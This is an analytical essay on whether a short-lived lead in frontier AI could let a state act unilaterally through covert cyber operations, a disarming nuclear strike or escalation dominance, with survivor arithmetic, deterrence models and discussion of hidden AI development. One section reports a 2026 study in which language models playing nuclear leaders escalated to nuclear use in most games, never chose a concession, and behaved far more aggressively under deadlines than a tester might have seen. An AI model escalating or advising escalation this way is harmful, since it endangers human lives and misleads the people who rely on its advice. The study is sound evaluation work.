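The record so far supports the view that cyber operations dampen conflict, since none has yet led to a conventional war. But most of that record comes from periods when no side thought it had a large advantage that would soon disappear. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Healey and Robert Jervis, argues that cyber operations can relieve pressure in quieter times but tempt states to strike early in an acute crisis, because they work best as a surprise. A temporary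 AI lead would strengthen that temptation. Persistent engagement may therefore describe ordinary rivalry fairly well but be a poor guide to a crisis in which one side has a model like Mythos and the other expects to have one within months.

### Which uses could be unilateral

Covert collection is the cyber operation most likely to stay one-sided. A rival cannot answer an intrusion it has not noticed, and governments rarely treat spying as an act of war when they do notice it. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken personnel records on about 22 million people, but it did not respond with an attack. Both countries spy on each other constantly, so the AI leader would have no monopoly on espionage, but it could learn things its rival had no equivalent way to find out.

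Dormant access can stay one-sided while it stays hidden, but it is less safe because a defender who finds it may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to read files or to shut the system down. Mistaking one for the other could be extremely dangerous in a network connected to nuclear weapons. Quiet sabotage may also stop being one-sided once it is discovered. Iran's engineers at first blamed faulty equipment for their broken centrifuges, and Iranian hackers retaliated only after the cause had become public.

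Open disruption between the United States and China would probably be two-sided. An American attack that blacked out Shanghai would reveal the flaws it exploited, and China could use access it already has to attack American water and power systems in response. Lewis thinks fear of a larger war already deters the major powers from such attacks, and that Mythos does not change this. The AI leader might avoid retaliation if it attacked a country with few hackers and no powerful ally.

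## Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to using an AI lead one-sidedly, because a state does not need good AI to fire them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) counts 40 Russian launchers for the SS-18, a missile that entered service in 1988 and can carry up to ten warheads. A country could fall a decade behind in AI and still destroy American cities with weapons of that age. To be safe from retaliation, the country leading in AI would have to disarm its rival almost completely.

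In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed three ways a state might disarm a nuclear-armed rival. It could destroy the rival's weapons before they are fired, cut the rival's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down the missiles. A real attempt would probably combine all three, since missile defence could intercept weapons that the first strike missed, and disrupting communications would give the attacker more time to find them.

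### The arithmetic of survivors

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 show how much an attacker would have to destroy.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |

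*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al., July 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, but El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* notes that it added only about 20 in 2025. To reach 1,000 even by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 a year. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and no treaty limits China's.

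A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of 600 Chinese warheads would leave 30. China might be unable to fire some of those, because it stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. But each of its six submarines carries 12 missiles, so an attacker that missed a single submarine at sea could face those 12.

Destroying every weapon is much harder than destroying any one of them. Suppose an attacker must hit 100 launchers and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per launcher, the chance is about 90 per cent. For China's 132 truck-mounted launchers, the chances are about 27 and 88 per cent, and the attacker would still have to deal with the silos and submarines.

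These calculations assume that misses are independent, but one fault could cause many misses. In the extreme case, the attacker's tracking system has a 99 per cent chance of working for all 100 launchers and a 1 per cent chance of failing for all of them. The average number of survivors is still one. The chance of destroying every launcher rises from 37 per cent to 99 per cent, but a failure leaves the rival with all 100. Aiming more missiles at each target can make up for independent misses, but it does not help if the tracking system has sent every missile to the wrong place. The attacker's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether the risk of a shared failure is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

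### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining signals that reveal little on their own, such as a faint noise, a slight disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field and a surface wake that a radar satellite can sometimes detect. It could also steer underwater drones that follow a submarine once it is found.

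Better software cannot remove the physical limits of the sensors used to find submarines. A submarine's magnetic signal falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance leaves only an eighth of it. Lasers on satellites can detect submarines down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud or sea ice.

The attacker also needs a very recent position for each submarine. A one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a modern submarine within 2.25 miles, according to Pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* A submarine moving at five knots travels almost six miles in an hour, so an hour after the last sighting it could be anywhere in an area that would take at least seven charges to cover. After three hours, the area would take about 59.

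A country can protect its submarines without AI as good as its rival's. China and Russia keep theirs near home, where friendly ships and underwater sensors can detect drones trailing them. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a recent study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

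The United States had periods of success in tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy says that American tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike, but the episode shows that a state can fail to fix such a weakness for years.

Launchers on trucks are easier to find. Russia and China normally keep them in known garrisons, so a surprise attack might catch most of them without any new technology. Once the launchers disperse, an attacker would need something like a large constellation of radar satellites, which can detect trucks at night and through cloud. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028. AI can search the images much faster than human analysts and reduce the area the attacker must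 bomb.

Radar cannot penetrate fine metal mesh or reach into some mountain valleys. Pimpale thinks a defender could cover remote roads with mesh and cloth, and put out decoy trucks, within a few months. Longer-lasting protection would require sealed tunnels, which would turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one. A government that feared losing its deterrent would probably pay for the tunnels.

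### Stopping the order to retaliate

Missile silos can't be hidden, so China would need to launch its silo-based missiles before an incoming strike hit them. A missile from the United States takes about 30 minutes to reach China, but one fired on a low path from a submarine off the coast could hit even an inland silo in about ten. The Pentagon thinks China's satellites can get a warning to a command centre within three to four minutes, according to Kristensen and Korda. That would leave China about six minutes to decide, send the order and launch. Pimpale considers attacking silos the part of a first strike that depends least on AI, since the missiles needed to do it already exist.

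AI could further delay a rival's retaliation by finding flaws in the software that carries warnings and orders, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did in civilian programs. A false report of a fault, or a jammed satellite link, might make leaders hesitate for a few more minutes. Communications with submarines are especially vulnerable. The American aircraft that would replace destroyed ground transmitters send at about a ninth of the transmitters' power, so an enemy could jam the signal.

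Other parts of the system are much harder to reach. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. AI may well find such a bunker, but the attacker would still need bombs that can destroy it. Winter-Levy adds that an intruder has to stay inside the rival's network until the day of the attack, and that a rival who discovered the intrusion could take it for the start of a nuclear war.

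A state can also arrange to retaliate without a new order from its leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia has the Soviet-era Perimeter system, which Winter-Levy describes as designed to trigger retaliation automatically, while Pimpale says it passes the authority to launch to officers in a bunker. In either case, killing the leadership would not reliably prevent a response. Pimpale estimates that it would gain the attacker about ten minutes, but it would also kill the people who could have agreed to surrender.

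### Shooting down what survives

The warheads of a long-range missile travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, often among decoys that cost much less than an interceptor. AI could help predict the warheads' paths, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn from data about the rival's decoys, and the rival could make its test flights misleading.

According to Pimpale, the United States currently has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each of 11 warheads, one fewer than a single Chinese submarine carries, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all 11, assuming independent misses and no decoys.

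The planned Golden Dome system would add interceptors in orbit, which could hit a missile during its slow early climb, before it releases warheads and decoys. But at any given moment, most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on GreaterWrong, says that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 orbital interceptors. At that ratio, the roughly 100,000 that Pimpale proposes could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one place, and fewer of a faster-climbing type. That would be far too few to stop China's full force, but might be enough to stop the missiles left after a successful first strike.

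Cost estimates for an American missile shield vary widely. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts Golden Dome at $1.2 trillion, while Winter-Levy mentions about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A rival could also bypass the shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and a desperate government could smuggle bombs into the attacker's territory.

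### Pimpale's argument about cost

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) accepts that a disarming strike is infeasible today, but argues that this is mainly because of its cost. The attacker would have to prevent the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept whatever survived. It would also have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale considers none of this physically impossible.

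The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can always overwhelm the defence for a tenth of the money. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defence would have the advantage. The state with better AI could then afford large constellations of surveillance satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors.

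Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. The evidence comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of this is office work that AI might do. Components could become cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

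Better accuracy would make the nuclear taboo less of an obstacle. A missile that lands within a few metres of a silo can destroy it with a much smaller warhead, and Pimpale estimates that a strike with such weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Leaders might be more willing to consider such a strike, but it would still be a nuclear attack on a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons if anything went wrong.

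The company accounts support a smaller saving than Pimpale forecasts. If AI made research, administration and sales free but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall to between 31 and 51 per cent of their present level. For total costs to fall to a tenth, production would also have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper. Some of that reduction is plausible, since production includes engineering work that AI could do, but much of production is welding, assembly and materials.

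Even a tenfold cost reduction would not reverse the cost ratio in Pimpale's example. It would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the attacker might need several interceptors per missile. A first strike would improve the attacker's odds by leaving fewer missiles to intercept. The example also assumes that only one side's costs fall. If China gets comparable AI a few months later, its missiles and decoys become cheaper too.

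### Why a leader might not trust the plan

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued against this kind of forecast three months before Pimpale's article appeared. They accept that AI will improve an attacker's chances in several ways, but stress that nobody can test the whole plan. A navy can practise following one submarine, but not destroying every Chinese submarine, launcher and command post within minutes. Testing malware on the real Chinese network might start a war, and simulations would reflect only what the attacker already knew about the rival's secrets.

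Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the system was right and had identified every decoy, then order hundreds or thousands of nuclear strikes on that basis. Every strike would rely on the same system, so even a small doubt about it would apply to the whole attack. Delaney also expects complete success to be very difficult, possibly even with an early superintelligence, and thinks dozens of warheads could survive.

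Strategists disagree about how complete the strike would have to be. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal is of little use, because the remainder could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long followed another view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, being able to destroy only part of an arsenal still has value, perhaps most of all because it makes threats more believable. But a strike after which the attacker expects to lose two cities is not unilateral use, and few leaders would choose it in peacetime, though a leader who believed that a nuclear attack was already coming might.

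AI can also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute expects it to improve camouflage and deception, for instance through underwater drones that adjust their noise to imitate a missile submarine, or false images inserted into a satellite feed. If China built four convincing decoys for each of its 132 mobile launchers, an attacker aiming two warheads at every launcher and decoy would need 1,320 warheads, about three-quarters of the number the United States has deployed. Attacking China's silos would require more.

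Pimpale answers that the state with better AI can develop responses to the rival's countermeasures faster than the rival can invent new ones. That may be true of software, but it is less convincing for mesh, decoys and trucks, which the defender can put in place before the attacker has confirmed that they are there. The defender also needs only to create some doubt, because the attacker has to be nearly certain.

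### Whether a lead would last long enough

Pimpale estimates that a state could carry out a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. New satellites would take at least a year or two, and the full system for finding submarines two to four years. A rival would need five to seven years to build new submarines in response, even if AI did most of the design. Pimpale expects the greatest uncertainty to be the move from prototype to mass production, because much of the knowledge involved is unwritten and AI systems would have little material to learn from.

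Pimpale puts the American lead over China at seven months, close to the lags that testers have measured. If the United States needed two years to prepare a strike, it would have no window for unilateral use, because China would reach the same AI capability 17 months before the strike was ready. If preparation took five years, China would reach it 53 months before.

For the lead to last, the replication lag would have to grow to more than three times its present length. Pimpale suggests that this could happen if governments treated AI research as a national secret and stopped researchers from taking what they know to other developers, and that automated AI research could also widen the gap. Even a seven-month lag might be enough if AI cut the preparation time, including factory work and launches, to less than seven months.

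Disarmament would also work only if the rival failed to use the time it had to prepare. The rival could see thousands of new satellites and interceptors being deployed, and it could start by building decoys and covered roads, which do not require a frontier model. But Winter-Levy points out that China might not know anything had changed if better AI suddenly let the United States find launchers in images it already collects. This is the most plausible source of a short window of vulnerability because it requires only software, but it would not solve the problems of submarines and missile defence.

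Other nuclear states may be easier to disarm than China. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to protect its forces better, and that a state without its own AI can do little with this time. The essay concludes that the United States would probably fail to disarm China, which has its own AI industry. It makes this claim less confidently about Russia and predicts that the smaller nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable. Russia can at least download Chinese open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier, as long as China keeps publishing them and Russia can find the chips to run them.

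North Korea has about 60 warheads. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave three, few enough for existing American interceptors to have a good chance of protecting the United States. Those interceptors would not protect Seoul, which is within range of North Korea's shorter-range missiles.

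## Whether superiority assures escalation dominance

A state that cannot disarm a nuclear-armed rival might still hope to control a conflict with it. If the state would have the advantage at every level of fighting, the rival might back down early without using its nuclear weapons. A lead in AI seems well suited to this because it could improve cyber operations, drones and intelligence at the same time.

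### Kahn's ladder and the condition for dominance

Kahn divided conflict into 44 rungs in *On Escalation*, the 1965 book that made the ladder famous. According to The Harvard Crimson (1965), the lowest is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. The highest is "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal to do as much damage as it can. In *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, Fitzsimmons (2017) counts two dozen levels beyond the first use of nuclear weapons, including a harmless demonstration explosion, strikes on troops and small attacks on civilians. Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thinking about crises and did not expect every crisis to follow it (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022).

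Kahn's definition required an advantage on only part of the escalation ladder. To dominate a whole conflict, a side needs an advantage at every rung, and its opponent must never prefer moving to another rung over conceding. In Fitzsimmons's terms, the opponent must always see further escalation as a losing bet.

A hypothetical dispute over an island shows why a side needs both. The numbers are each side's total expected loss from a conflict that goes no higher than the level named. If the rival simply gives up the island, it loses 20.

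| Highest level of conflict | Leader's loss | Rival's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 5 | 25 |
| Drone war around the island | 10 | 40 |
| Attacks on satellites | 12 | 15 |
| Limited nuclear strikes | 60 | 80 |

The leader does better at all four levels, but it does not have escalation dominance. The rival would rather attack the satellites that guide the leader's drones, and lose 15, than concede and lose 20. Even if better drones doubled the rival's losses in the drone war to 80, the rival would still attack the satellites.

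Attacking American satellites is a realistic way to escalate. *Dangerous Thresholds* warned in 2008 that they were tempting targets because they were largely undefended and some were within reach of advanced opponents. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, describes a more extreme option. A nuclear explosion high above the sea off a rival's coast could destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. A state losing the AI race might gamble that its opponent would reply only in kind. China could also answer a cyberattack by using its existing access to American infrastructure.

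Losing states have often looked for another way to escalate, with mixed results. In the First World War, Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare to break the stalemate, which helped bring the United States into the war against it. Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991 to change the course of a war it was losing, but Israel stayed out. Perkovich (2026) writes in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* that when Russia faced a severe defeat around Kherson in the autumn of 2022, concern about nuclear use rose to a level not seen since the Cuban missile crisis. Russia lost the city without using a nuclear weapon. The weaker side may therefore fail when it escalates, or decide not to, but the stronger side can hardly count on either.

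*Dangerous Thresholds* found from historical cases that trying to impose dominance on a committed opponent more often led both sides to escalate. Where one side did achieve dominance, it had usually found a weakness that its opponent could not protect and would not accept losses over. Sometimes that opponent was the United States, which was unwilling to accept many casualties when its stakes in a conflict were low. The study concludes that dominance is easiest to achieve where escalation matters least, against a weak state without nuclear weapons, and that seeking it against even a small nuclear power is dangerous. It also found that American and Chinese military doctrine both stressed surprise and deep strikes, and that each side seemed to expect that it would suppress the other's escalation, although both could not be right.

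Even real superiority deters only if the opponent recognises it. Fitzsimmons adds that newer weapons have made the order of the rungs on the escalation ladder unclear. Governments may disagree about whether a cyberattack on the American power grid is more serious than a missile strike on a base in Europe, so one side could climb several rungs in its opponent's view while believing it had not escalated at all.

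### Crises as contests over risk

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that once each side can destroy the other whatever happens on the battlefield, neither can believably threaten to start an all-out nuclear war, because it would be threatening suicide. But either side can practise brinkmanship by doing something that might let events get out of control, such as putting bombers on alert or stopping ships at sea. The side that first finds the shared danger intolerable backs down.

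Robert Jervis argued in the 1980s that escalation dominance makes little sense under these conditions. Winning a conventional war does not make a country safer from nuclear attack, so the loser can still frighten it by making the war more dangerous.

Kahn was closer to this view than the ladder suggests. He too called escalation a "competition in risk-taking", according to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books. But Kahn thought accidental nuclear annihilation was unlikely, while Schelling's theory works only if leaders could really lose control, or at least believe they could.

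The political scientist Robert Powell worked out how much risk a side should accept. The version here follows Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, with slightly different notation. Let *W* be the value to a side of winning, *S* the value of conceding and *D* the value of disaster, which is a large negative number. If the chance of disaster is *r*, and the side is sure to win if disaster does not happen, then standing firm is worth on average

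(1 − *r*)*W* + *rD*

It should stand firm as long as this is at least *S*. Rearranging gives the highest risk it should accept:

*r* = (*W* − *S*) / (*W* − *D*)

A larger stake raises the limit, and a worse disaster lowers it. The table applies the formula to a leader and two possible opponents.

| Side | *W* | *S* | *D* | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader without protection | 10 | 0 | −100 | 9% |
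| Leader whose superiority halves the harm | 10 | 0 | −50 | 17% |
| Opponent with a larger stake and no protection | 30 | 0 | −100 | 23% |
| Opponent whose government might fall if it concedes | 10 | −20 | −100 | 27% |

Superiority nearly doubles the risk the leader can accept, but either opponent would accept more. When conceding is worth zero, the most risk a side will accept depends only on the ratio of its stake to the harm it would suffer. A leader with a third of its opponent's stake would therefore have to prevent two-thirds of the harm to itself to accept as much risk as its opponent.

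Such unequal stakes are plausible in the conflicts that American planners worry about. Fitzsimmons suggests that Chinese leaders could come to believe that their regime's survival depends on victory over Taiwan, while American interests there are more abstract, such as regional stability and the credibility of American promises.

The formula gives an upper limit on risk, and a sensible government would usually stop well below it. Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which each side bids an amount of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk until the lower bidder drops out. In one of his examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's limit is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own limit is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because holding out longer would improve its chance of winning but not guarantee it.

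If both sides in Powell's model knew which of them would accept more risk, the less determined side would concede at once and no crisis would occur. Dangerous crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more determined one.

Marc Trachtenberg argues in H-Diplo's *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that this theory relies on a disputed idea of inadvertent war, which strategists took from the outbreak of war in 1914. But his own earlier work on the Cuban missile crisis gives the theory some support. Powell quotes his finding that leading officials believed nuclear war could come without anyone deliberately deciding to start it, and that they consciously used this risk to pressure the Soviet Union. Their belief was enough to make brinkmanship possible, even if the actual danger was smaller than they thought.

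### What partial protection does

Powell developed the model to study missile defence, but it applies to anything that reduces the harm a leader would suffer, including an AI system that helped destroy some of the rival's weapons before launch. If protection prevents a share *e* of the harm, the value of disaster changes from *D* to (1 − *e*)*D*. The limit for the leader in the table above rises as follows:

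| Share of harm prevented | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 67% |

Most of the gain from defences comes when protection is nearly complete. Powell found that moderately good defences hardly changed how often the United States would intervene against a small nuclear power, or how often that power would resist.

He also found that better defences could make a nuclear attack more likely. Without defences, the United States would back down early from an opponent that was clearly more determined. Having them would lead it to press harder, and it would become less obvious which side would give way. The probability of an attack would fall below its original level only if the defences were almost flawless. As defences first improved, even the chance that a weapon would get through and hit the United States would rise. The United States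 would still be better off on average, because it would win more often, despite the greater risk of disaster.

### The case that superiority still pays

Defenders of superiority can accept the formula but argue that Schelling's followers leave out a stronger side's ability to limit the damage to itself and increase the damage to its rival. If superiority doubled the harm to the opponent with a stake of 30, from −100 to −200, that opponent's limit would drop from 23 to 13 per cent. This is below the leader's 17 per cent, so the leader would become the more determined side. The argument works best against an opponent with much left to lose. If a country already expects to lose its main cities and its government, the leader's ability to destroy its smaller towns too will not make it much more cautious.

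In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a RAND study from the 1960s, Brodie argued from American experience that the growing American advantage at higher levels of conflict "does and should matter". He saw strong evidence that Moscow understood how badly it would do if a conflict became nuclear. Statistical studies of nuclear crises have not settled whether he was right.

Superiority in ordinary weapons may matter even more. According to Powell's later article *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), standard accounts of brinkmanship leave military strength out of the contest "largely by assumption". But a state that sends more forces into a crisis improves its chance of winning the fight and also makes the crisis more dangerous. In Powell's revised model, a challenger uses less of its strength when the defender is likely to be more determined. Even a state with far better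 drones might therefore hold many of them back.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can sometimes escape this trade-off by using conventional threats to coerce a nuclear-armed opponent. One of its two conditions is that the challenger has an option that would succeed militarily without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect. Better AI could create more of these options, such as a fleet of underwater drones that could stop a landing without striking the attacker's mainland, though the attacker would also have to regard its mainland as the threshold.

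A strong enough side might also win before anything has time to go wrong. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war that may end on the battlefield or turn nuclear by accident. Evenly matched armies take longer to reach a result, so they spend longer exposed to accidents. If *p* is one side's chance of winning the conventional war, the probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

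*n* / (*n* + *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*)))

where *n* sets how quickly accidents lead to nuclear use and *α* how quickly the war ends conventionally. If *n* and *α* are equal, an even war has a 20 per cent chance of turning nuclear. With a 90 per cent chance of victory for one side, this falls to about 8 per cent, and at 99 per cent it falls to 1 per cent. An AI lead that turned an even contest into a very one-sided one could make the war much safer for both countries. But if the weaker side had the better AI and used it only to catch up, the danger would rise.

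Schram uses the model to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so forcefully when Western intervention was possible. A slow campaign would have given the West more time to intervene. But the Soviet Union already had troops in Hungary and never had to fight NATO there, so the case is weak evidence about a quick victory over another nuclear power. Schram also leaves open whether a larger opening strike or faster decisions, both of which a war fought with advanced AI would probably involve, would add to the nuclear risk.

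A large enough gap would restore dominance even in the brinkmanship model. If the leader could prevent 95 per cent of the harm, it would accept a risk of 67 per cent, and neither opponent in the earlier table could outlast it. But the leader would need to be almost able to disarm its rival, which is very hard because submarines and mobile missiles can survive an attack. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* accepts that explosive progress in AI could eventually create such a gap, but doubts that any government could be confident beforehand that it would be the one ahead.

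### The stability-instability paradox

A secure nuclear balance can make smaller conflicts more likely. If neither side could gain by striking first, both may expect a limited fight to stay limited, and so feel freer to start one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war around Kargil the following year.

Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, tested the idea with new data on nuclear forces and found that several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. Few pairs of nuclear-armed rivals exist, so a few conflict-prone pairs can strongly influence such a result.

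The paradox suggests that AI superiority would be most useful in conflicts too small to threaten either side's survival, such as a drone clash over a disputed reef. The stronger side has an interest in keeping nuclear weapons out of such a conflict, since it expects to win the local fight. The weaker side may want to link the two, as NATO did for much of the Cold War. Because it expected Soviet forces to have the advantage in a conventional war in Europe, NATO made the prospect of limited nuclear escalation central to its strategy.

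Two possible uses of an AI lead therefore conflict. If the leader uses AI to track its rival's submarines and missile launchers, it weakens the nuclear stability that would make using its better drones less risky. The rival may treat a small defeat as preparation for a disarming strike and respond as if much more than a reef were at stake.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) tested many of these ideas by having three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and better technology, and the other had 347 warheads and a larger army.

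Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intended action. They then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the opponent's choice. The 30 options were adapted from Kahn's ladder and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more severe one.

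At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

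The results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In the four games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority, with 57 per cent of the two sides' combined nuclear strength by Payne's measure, but it lost them all. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and mostly won. Payne concludes that superiority does not benefit a side unless its opponents expect that side to use it.

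This result agrees with brinkmanship theory, but the game's rules helped produce it. Each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A cautious player would therefore lose territory however many warheads it had. In a real crisis, a government that escalates further than its opponent may gain nothing or unite other countries against it.

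The study is much better evidence of how these models play a game than of what governments would do. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the models, unlike governments, had no population to protect and no reason to fear dying. The models had also learned from a large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Payne cites an earlier experiment in which language models acted significantly more aggressively than human national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The study also cannot measure the effect of a deadline precisely, because it included only 21 games, and those with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones, which may behave differently.

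The results would matter more directly to a government that asked such a model for advice. On the game's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline might have thought the model restrained enough to be a safe adviser.

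## How hidden development affects both sides' confidence

The United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test, of 29 August 1949, by using aircraft filters to collect radioactive dust, which can drift thousands of miles from an explosion. An AI company that finishes training a stronger model leaves no such trace, so its rivals may learn of the model only through an announcement, a spy or a leak.

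### What the filters caught in 1949

On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filter papers. Burr (2009), drawing on declassified documents, reports that the flight set off the 112th alert of the American detection system. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. According to an insider account by Northrup and Rock, the first paper gave 85 counts a minute, which was enough for an alert only because the threshold had dropped from 100 to 50 a month earlier. A second paper from the same aircraft gave 153, so the Air Force would probably have noticed anyway. It then sent out 92 special flights, which collected more than 500 radioactive samples. While scientists were still analysing them, the Pentagon's research board ordered a halt to further spending on the programme, and the Air Force had to get the order reversed.

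According to Foreign Policy, the CIA's director told President Truman on 9 September 1949 of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, but American intelligence was not yet sure what it was. Eleven days later, CIA analysts repeated their earlier forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet atomic bomb.

The Modern War Institute notes that some senior officials doubted the evidence of a Soviet bomb even after the laboratories had confirmed it. Time's *Of A-Bombs & Squirrel Heads* reports that Truman told an interviewer shortly after leaving office in 1953, "I am not convinced they have the bomb." By then the Atomic Energy Commission had said several times that the Soviet Union had exploded three bombs. A congressional committee replied to Truman that a board of leading physicists had been unanimous.

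The Modern War Institute thinks neither side will have good enough intelligence to tell when the other has reached superintelligence, and that even the side that builds it may recognise it only gradually. It expects nothing like the air filters that detected the first Soviet atomic test. AI systems improve by degrees, whereas a bomb either explodes or fails to, so a doubter would have much more to argue about than Truman did when he questioned whether the Soviets had the bomb.

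### What an outsider can see

Large data centres are easy to find. Satellites can photograph the buildings, the cooling equipment and the electrical substations, and the power supply gives a rough estimate of how many chips are inside. A site that draws 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. Company accounts and export licences give a second estimate, though smuggling makes it less reliable. Anyone can test a released product.

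None of this shows what the chips are used for or how good the developer's algorithms are. The same 70,000 chips could be used to train one large model, answer customers' questions or design a weapon. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Dotterrer reports, a developer whose unpublished methods were a year ahead of an observer's guess would get as much from 70,000 chips as the observer expected from 210,000.

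Governments have hidden important algorithms before. Pruet and colleagues point out that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, years before it appeared in the open literature, and kept it secret. They add that science has until now needed many people and a lot of money, which made it partly visible to rivals. If AI could make major discoveries inside a small data centre, outsiders might see almost nothing until somebody used the results.

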